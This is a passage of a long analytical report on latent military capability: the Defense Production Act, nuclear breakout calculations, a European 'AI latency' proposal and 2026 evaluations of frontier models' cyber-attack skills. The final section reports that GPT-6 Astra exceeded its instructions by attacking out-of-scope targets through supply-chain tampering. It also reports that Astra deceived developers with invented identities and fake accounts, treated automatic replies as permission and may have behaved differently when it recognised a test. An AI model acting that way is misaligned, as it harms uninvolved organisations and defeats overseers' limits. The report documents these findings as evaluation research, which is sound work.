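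At Willow Run, Ford brought managers, toolmakers and a way of organising production to a new site with new equipment, and converted very little existing plant. An estimate of latent capability based on idle car lines would have missed most of what the company contributed and overstated what its existing machines could do. Ford could not have hidden the work, because the factory had 3.5 million square feet of floor space and a mile-long assembly line, and took a year and a half to produce its first aircraft. The company and the government had also made the decision together, by contract, nine months before the United States entered the war.

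### How wartime powers became the Defense Production Act

During the war Roosevelt's government could order factories to put military work first and could decide who received scarce materials, mostly under the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Much of that authority lapsed when the war ended. In September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gave President Truman similar powers. According to the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts expire in 1953, including the one that let the government requisition property. The other three have survived through at least 53 reauthorisations.

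Each of the surviving powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) addresses a problem that delayed production in 1941. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how these powers work.

- **Priority orders.** The president can require a company to accept a defence contract and put it ahead of other work. A machine-tool maker with a full order book would have to serve the bomber plant before its civilian customers.
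- **Allocation.** The government can direct scarce materials, services and facilities to particular uses. Before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market.
- **Financial incentives.** The government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. These pay for capacity that a company would not build at its own risk. One form of incentive, which covers purchases and subsidies, needs an act of Congress above $50 million, but presidents have often waived that requirement.
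- **Surveys of industry.** The president can demand information from anyone if he considers it necessary to administer the Act. Reuther and his critics disagreed about what tools Detroit had, which is the sort of question a survey can answer. The law keeps most answers confidential. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which by itself would not trouble a large company.

The Act now defines national defence to include energy, space, stockpiling, critical infrastructure and some emergency preparedness, as well as weapons. In 2023, Joe Biden's administration used the Act's power to collect information to require reports from AI developers.

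Another provision of the Defense Production Act lets competing firms make voluntary agreements to coordinate defence work. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that President Trump invoked this provision in June 2026 so that munitions makers could work together on supply problems. The arrangement resembles the wartime Automotive Council for War Production, through which car makers shared information and resources.

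### Whether an order can compel a new product

Lawyers disagree about whether a priority order under the Defense Production Act can make a company produce something it does not already sell. Those who think it can point to the Act's wording, which lets the president require anyone he finds capable of filling an order to accept it. A company could count as capable if it has the skill and plant to make a product, even if it has never offered it. In March 2020, for example, Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so no court had to rule on whether the government could force it to.

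The narrow reading relies on the idea of priority, since an order can move a customer to the front of the queue only if the company already supplies the product. The Commerce Department's regulations support this reading because they let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The structure of the Act also supports it. Congress let the power to requisition property expire and offered money for new capacity, which would be less necessary if the president could order companies to create it. Defenders of the broad reading can reply that the regulations do not limit the statute and that the department could change them.

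The narrow reading seems the safer guide to how the government normally uses the power, but no court has settled the question. For heavy industry, practical obstacles matter at least as much as the law. Even though Ford was willing, it needed 19 months to finish its first bomber at Willow Run, and an order could not have supplied the missing tools. A software company might be able to change its product in days, so the legal limit matters more to it. The Department of Defense's threat in 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic made the legal question urgent for AI models.

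### Which powers are in force in late 2026

Congress has always given most of the Act an expiry date. A stopgap spending law moved the latest one from 30 September 2026 to 11 December 2026 (Section 2004 of the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the measure 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and it became law in early September.

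| Authority | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Priority orders | in force until 11 December |
| Allocation | in force until 11 December |
| Financial incentives | in force until 11 December |
| Surveys of industry | in force until 11 December |
| Voluntary agreements | permanent |
| Requisition of property | expired in 1953 |
| Wage and price controls | expired in 1953 |

The government is using these powers. In October the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in incentives for oil refineries. In November the defence and commerce departments announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to a press release that Newsroom America files under the Defense Production Act. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the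 Act's programmes since the 2020 budget year, and the sums may grow much larger, as the Department of Defense asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

The same stopgap law, however, restrains mobilisation for now. It generally bars the Department of Defense from using the money it provides to start producing new items or to raise production rates above those of 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The department can therefore get its orders filled first more easily than it can pay for more production.

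The powers can also lapse, as they did from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, though they could arguably keep placing rated orders under some existing ones. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. The bill would also require a president to declare a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency before using priority orders to direct a company's production.

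## Nuclear latency and the calculation of breakout time

Nuclear latency is a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons that it does not have. Analysts can measure it better than the military potential of airlines or car plants, because every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is very hard to make. This is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form bombs use. A country must either enrich uranium, usually in centrifuges that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium.

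Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, divides making a nuclear weapon into three steps: obtaining fissile material, building a weapon from it, and fitting the weapon to a missile or other delivery system. The first step is by far the hardest, so outsiders who know which enrichment and reprocessing plants a country has can tell a good deal about how close it is to a bomb.

The plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a power station needs far more enrichment than a bomb does. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, an Iranian enrichment industry large enough to supply the country's reactor at Bushehr could instead produce the uranium for about 25 simple bombs a year.

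### Counting enrichment and reprocessing plants

Earlier scholars had measured nuclear latency much as Mearsheimer measured latent power, by adding up general indicators such as steel production, electricity output and numbers of engineers. Published counts of latent nuclear powers ranged from 34 to 69 countries. Jo and Gartzke's index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, although none could make fissile material.

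The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants covering 1939 to 2012. It records when each plant operated, how large it was, whether it served a military purpose, whether it was built in secret and whether international inspectors had access. The first version listed 241 plants in 31 countries, and only 10 of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), a later version released for public use, has 253 plants. In his 2024 book, Fuhrmann puts the number of countries at 33.

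Fuhrmann and Tkach's count would miss a well-hidden plant, because they searched only countries that had operated a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. This matters because 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret. Their basic yes-or-no measure treats a laboratory that can extract a little plutonium the same as a commercial enrichment plant, although researchers can filter the data by size. The data also don't cover bomb designers, explosives experts or missiles.

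About 60 percent of the plants had a military use, but that figure includes plants in countries that already had the bomb. Russia and the United States built nearly 40 percent of the military plants. The count by country is more informative about latency. Of the 31 countries, 22 built at least one plant with a military purpose, and only 10 acquired nuclear weapons. At least 12 countries without the bomb therefore got some of their capacity from military work.

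### A worked breakout calculation

Analysts calculate breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade material for one nuclear weapon, because a count of its plants does not show how fast it could do this. They conventionally assume that one weapon needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

An enrichment plant takes in uranium (the feed) and splits it into a richer part (the product) and a poorer part (the waste, or tails). Let P, F and T be the masses of product, feed and tails, and let p, f and t be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The uranium-235 that goes in must come out again, which fixes the amount of feed:

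F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Energy Education's *Separative work unit* sets out the calculation, which first assigns a value to uranium at each concentration x:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

The separative work is the total value of the two outputs minus the value of the feed:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

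Suppose a plant makes 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving tails at 0.3 percent. It needs 28 × 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 6,111 kilograms of feed, and produces 6,083 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each mass by its value, then adding the product and tails and subtracting the feed, gives 49 + 35,107 − 29,754, or about 5,400 separative work units.

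An operator in a hurry can leave more uranium-235 in the tails. At 0.4 percent, the enrichment work falls to about 4,800 units, but the plant needs about 8.1 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 6.1.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, US officials credited each IR-1 with 0.9 to 1.0 units of enrichment work a year, while Iran used 0.66. At 1.0, the machines would need just under 13 months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, compared with a little over 14 months at 0.9 and more than 19 at Iran's figure. The deal's well-known breakout time of about a year was based on the US assumption, which was the more cautious one for a government worried about a bomb.

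### How a stock of enriched uranium shortens the time

Most of the work comes in the early stages, when the plant has to process tonnes of material to remove the unwanted uranium. A country that holds enriched uranium has already done that part. The table gives the results of the same formula for different starting materials, assuming a product of 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 5,060 machines that each do one unit of work a year.

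| Feed | Left in tails | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6,111 kg | 5,402 units | 12.8 months |
| 3.5% | 0.711% | 896 kg | 1,512 units | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 3.5% | 147 kg | 294 units | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 63 units | 4 to 5 days |

These figures assume ideal conditions. Real centrifuges lose efficiency when linked together, and operators need time to rearrange them. Still, the second row is reasonably close to a published estimate. The Wisconsin Project lists breakout times of a year and 2.9 months for 5,060 centrifuges, and starting with a stock of 3.5 percent uranium would account for roughly that difference.

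This is why the deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. This contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, less than a quarter of what one bomb would need.

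The twelve-month figure depended partly on American officials' assumption that Iran would not, during a breakout, reinstall about 1,000 more powerful centrifuges that it had dismantled and stored. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* argues that this assumption was a mistake, since Iran put such machines back into service fairly quickly after the United States left the deal in 2018. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) put breakout time at 3.8 months as of February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

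Breakout time also leaves out the second and third of Fuhrmann's steps. This omission mattered far less in 2015, when making the material alone would have taken a year, than it did by June 2025. By then Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times the amount counted as enough for one weapon. The last row of the table suggests that Iran could have enriched enough of it for a bomb within days. Yet US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about three to six months to make the material and build a bomb, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). Nearly all of that time must have been for building the weapon, which the breakout formula does not cover.

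### Whether latency deters, buys concessions or provokes

A rival might leave a latent nuclear power alone for fear of pushing it to build a bomb, or attack it before it can build one. In the first test with their dataset, Fuhrmann and Tkach examined whether one country in a pair started a military dispute with the other in each year from 1945 to 2000. With other factors held at their average, a target with nuclear latency was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute than one without it. They called this a correlation. States that build enrichment plants may differ from others in ways the statistics do not capture.

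*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) used a different research design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined violent disputes and found no sign that latency deterred them. Latent states were, however, more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. The two studies' findings are compatible if latency discourages minor threats but does little to prevent fighting.

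Fuhrmann's 2024 book tries to explain the mixed results by separating countries that are racing to build a bomb from those that hold back. He describes three ways in which latency could deter:

- **Proliferation.** The state threatens to build nuclear weapons if a rival challenges it, without threatening to use them.
- **Delayed attack.** The state threatens to build a weapon and then use it, so the punishment comes days, weeks or months after the provocation.
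- **Doubt.** The state is so close to a bomb that a rival cannot be sure it does not already have one.

All of these threats have weaknesses. An attacker may hope to escape punishment because of the delay, carrying out the threat would seriously harm the latent state, and making it may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to help only a state that has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, faces high stakes and convinces others that it is not determined to build weapons.

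To test this, he studied pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 and used their votes at the United Nations to measure how closely their foreign policies matched. He compared changes in voting after one rival gained a plant with changes in similar pairs without one. When the new latent power showed restraint, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 percent closer over at least the next six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32 percent further apart. He also found that restrained latent powers faced fewer international crises, while unrestrained ones ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

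UN votes measure influence rather indirectly, and the result depends on how Fuhrmann classified each country's intentions. He could use historical evidence that a rival government did not have at the time. Deterrence depends on how a state looks to its rivals, and a restrained state may still look dangerous.

Volpe (2017), who also co-developed the dead-zone theory, examines in *Atomic Leverage* when a country can use latency to win concessions rather than to prevent an attack. Volpe argues that the country must convince the other side both that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will stop if it gets concessions. The threat is weak when the country has little nuclear technology, but when it has a great deal, its promise to stop is hard to believe and it has to give up more to prove it. Volpe finds that the "sweet spot" between these extremes begins around the point where a country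 can produce fissile material.

His evidence comes from case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea. The cases show how such bargaining works but are too few to show how often it succeeds. In another example, Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its secret centrifuge programme in return for relief from sanctions.

Iran seems to have gone past the sweet spot. It began enriching uranium to 20 and 60 percent in 2021. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, it probably hoped to push Washington back into the 2015 deal or into a new one. Brewer (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril*, calls Iran a hedger, a state that deliberately develops the option of a bomb without taking it. He sees no public evidence that Iran ever decided to build one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that between 2023 and 2025 Iran's security got worse as its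 nuclear capability grew, and that the capability failed to deter large attacks by Israel and then the United States.

Fuhrmann can reply that Iran failed to persuade its rivals of its restraint, so his theory would not have predicted deterrence. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If an attack is taken as proof that restraint was unconvincing, no attack can count against the theory. The stronger, practical lesson from Iran is that enriching to 60 percent shortened its breakout time and gave its enemies a reason to act before that time ran out.

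### What the strikes on Iran destroyed

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants, says the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said the main sites had been "totally obliterated". According to Michigan Public (2025), a preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the damage was limited and had set Iran's nuclear program back by months. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used satellite photographs and found significant damage, but it also described ways Iran could rebuild in secret.

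The stock of enriched uranium probably survived better than the plants. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in March 2026 that a tunnel complex at Isfahan had held a little over 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent and probably still did (The National, *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says*, 2026). Nearly all the separative work that a bomb requires has already been done on that stock, so a plant much smaller than the ones Iran lost could do the rest.

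After the first strikes on Iran, US intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the time it would need to build a bomb from 3–6 months to 9–12 months. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. After two months of fighting, the estimate had not changed, according to *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. The second campaign had focused on conventional military targets. On these estimates, the strikes delayed a bomb by three to nine months.

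They also left the outside world with little view of the programme. Inspectors monitor civilian nuclear plants mainly by accounting for nuclear material. Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its material, and inspectors check that the declared amounts are where they should be and that no one has diverted them to weapons. Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. If the checks stop for long enough, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge and can no longer be sure that the material it finds later is all there was.

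Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Since then, Iran has let them into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones. Its safeguards agreement also requires a special report on the state of its nuclear material after an attack, and the IAEA was still seeking that report in November 2025, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The agency relies instead on satellite images, which show vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels but not what is in them. It has never inspected another enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about shortly before the war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). In November 2026, the agency reported that it could not rule out diversion.

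Iran's reasons for refusing inspections bear on Vaynman and Volpe's argument that states accept nuclear inspections because inspectors learn little else of military value. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 each followed IAEA findings. This does not show that inspectors helped choose targets, but a list of nuclear plants is useful to an enemy that wants to bomb them.

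The strikes may also have strengthened the case in Tehran for a bomb. Grossi said he could not rule out that some in the government would now think one necessary. *The strategy Iran built for forty years*, from the Greek research institute ELIAMEP, argues that Iran will probably conclude that only a finished weapon prevents attack. Nobody outside Iran can say whether it will act on that view. The current estimate of nine months to a year measures what Iran could do, not whether it has started, and it rests on much poorer information than the estimate it replaced.

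### A proposal for European "AI latency"

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply the idea of nuclear latency to Europe's access to AI. European governments and businesses increasingly depend on frontier models from the United States and China, and they could lose access in a political crisis. Matching those models would cost too much, since one estimate puts a fully European set of digital technologies at $300 billion and ten years. They suggest that Europe instead keep the ability to produce a "good enough" model quickly. Their example is Japan, which has a large nuclear industry and a stock of plutonium but no bomb.

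They would begin with a group of willing countries, each with a national laboratory, a strong AI company such as France's Mistral, or something equivalent. The plan has five elements:

1. **A flagship model programme.** A permanent institution would practise adapting the best open-weight models and distilling them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Singapore's SEA-LION programme already adapts American and Chinese open-weight models in this way.
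2. **Data and computing.** Governments would pay for high-quality datasets and shared computers on their own soil, enough for serious training.
3. **Talent.** Europe would keep people who understand every stage of building a model, from preparing data to testing and deployment.
4. **Government practice.** Public bodies would buy some open-source systems and regularly switch between suppliers, so that they could replace a model in an emergency.
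5. **An agreed trigger.** Members would decide in advance what counts as a crisis and when to start building at full scale.

Possible triggers include sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation and interruptions to online model access that affect critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. They are right that a reserve is of little use if its owners cannot agree when to use it. But an armed attack is usually easier to recognise than economic pressure. A supplier might raise prices, delay its newest model or restrict a few features, and the members would have to decide whether any of these counted as a trigger. The proposal does not set thresholds for this.

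The comparison with nuclear latency works best for skills and institutions. Japan's engineers maintain their expertise by running a civilian nuclear industry, and European engineers could maintain theirs by adapting models for hospitals or tax offices. In both cases, the investment at least partly pays for itself in peacetime, and having the skills and institutions already in place shortens the delay between a political decision and a usable result.

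The nuclear comparison works less well for the material. Enrichment plants are a bottleneck because nobody can copy enriched uranium and each bomb uses some up, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model, and use does not deplete it. If Europe downloads a good model before a crisis, it mainly needs computers to run it, so its conversion time for that model could be very short. Training a new model takes longer and needs more computing power, which is the nearest thing to a bottleneck. Pruet and colleagues' Compute Mobilization Latency, the time it takes to bring new computing capacity online, measures part of that delay, but it has no fixed target like 28 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Uranium enriched to 90 percent will still be weapon-grade in ten years, while a model that is good enough in 2026 may be of little use by 2036.

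The nuclear research gives only limited support to the proposal's claim that the reserve would also deter. Fuhrmann argues that latency deters because rivals fear what the state might build, but an American or Chinese supplier has little reason to fear a second-rate European model. The supplier might fear losing European customers, so a credible substitute could still strengthen Europe's bargaining position, which is closer to what Volpe describes. Europe would also run much less risk of a preventive attack than Iran did, because its AI reserve would be mostly a substitute for services it already buys.

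## Cyber capability in general-purpose models: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI produced AI models that could take over simulated company networks without human help. They sell their models mainly for programming, research and office work. But armed forces and intelligence services break into networks to spy on rivals and disable their equipment, so a model with this skill has a fairly direct military use.

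The models' skill at hacking seems to come largely from general programming ability. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a program that exploits the mistake and work out why the first attempt failed. An engineer fixing a bug does much the same. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's August warning about its unreleased model Astra, reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together. The labs publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how much they also deliberately trained the models to hack.

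Testers have to measure a model's cyber capability by giving it tasks and seeing what it does, because there is no formula for it like the one for breakout time.

### Simulated attacks in April and May 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

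Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The attacker starts with a foothold inside, then explores and moves through the network until all of it is under the attacker's control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this.

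Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the first simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial equipment. But it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial controls.

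A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
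| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate of about 26 to 88 percent, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, though its product name had not changed. A government that tested only the versions a company announced could miss such a change.

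GPT-5.5's result also matters because a different company made the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one model family.

Both simulated networks were easy targets in some respects. Nobody was defending them, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

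### How fast the scores are rising

The institute also estimates a time horizon for each model. It rates several shorter cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

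2^(t / d)

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time at eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends. As of May the institute did not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate depends on a fairly small set of tasks. The institute timed human experts on a little over a third of them and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test cannot measure how much more it could do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

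The computing budget creates another difficulty. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because the newest models otherwise succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon for them. The limit makes results comparable between models, but the results understate what each model can do. The simulated network attacks allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the institute expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

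The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The research organisation METR measures time horizons for software tasks, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The similar pace is consistent with cyber skill rising with programming ability, but does not prove that it does.

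### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under what it calls its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

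- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, its first model to reach that level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

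OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how quickly cyber tests stop being useful. OpenAI had retired the puzzles and other tests it once used to identify a High model because its models had reached the top of the scale. Astra then scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the score was too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different one it recalled from 2024.

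OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The company's experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

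OpenAI also considered results from Irregular, an outside security company that worked with it on the evaluation. Irregular's tests used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

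That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra can defeat many hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and outsiders cannot compare their targets because OpenAI does not name its own. Irregular's difficulty ratings may also be unreliable, since Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard but only 30 percent of those rated medium. OpenAI's rating seems sensible as a precaution, because wrongly rating such a model as safe could do great harm. It is less convincing as a measurement, because OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the main tests and decided whether Astra met the definition.

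### Restricting the strongest versions

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from the start and launched it alongside Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival labs and other companies. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts the project's cost at more than $100 million.

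Epoch AI also sets out the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the more alarming claims about Mythos, but it is weaker evidence about military value. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some misuse, and a state that used a model for espionage would try to keep that secret.

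OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted what it would do for most users. The model refuses some requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect and block dangerous content. Approved defenders can get fuller access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of requests to write a demonstration attack, Astra completed 2.4 percent under ordinary access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their defences, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue still had limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of more open-ended cyber requests under it.

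These figures show conversion unusually clearly. Without changing the weights, OpenAI can make most of the difference between a cautious assistant and a capable attacker by changing an account's permissions. Ford's first bomber took 19 months, but OpenAI could presumably make this change in an afternoon, and it would be invisible from outside. The decision belongs to OpenAI as long as it controls the weights, which is partly why it began encrypting Astra's weights and tightening access to them.

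OpenAI has kept a similar arrangement for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model went on general release in November 2026, and OpenAI said that it had stricter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and that users needed extra vetting for wider access, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Astra attacks targets outside its instructions

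In September 2026 the institute published a test of whether Astra would follow orders to attack only certain targets. It ran the model before release, in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra disobeyed and completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

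Astra sometimes deceived people. It invented identities to mislead software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on targets outside those limits.

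OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. The company gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Both OpenAI's result and the institute's could be accurate, because the tests involved different instructions and incentives. The results show that a model's obedience in one test does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Astra may also have behaved differently in the institute's test because it recognised that the targets were simulated. The institute considers this possibility the main limitation of its result.

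For a military user, the September result shows both more capability and less control. A supply-chain attack can reach many organisations, including neutral and friendly ones, through one piece of software. A commander who ordered an attack on one network would not want the model to attack others. To be militarily useful, such a model would therefore also need to stay reliably within the limits it was given.

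### A hardened network in December 2026

The institute had meanwhile spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with help from an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped review the design. The network had stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

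GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave the models an objective but no method. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations.

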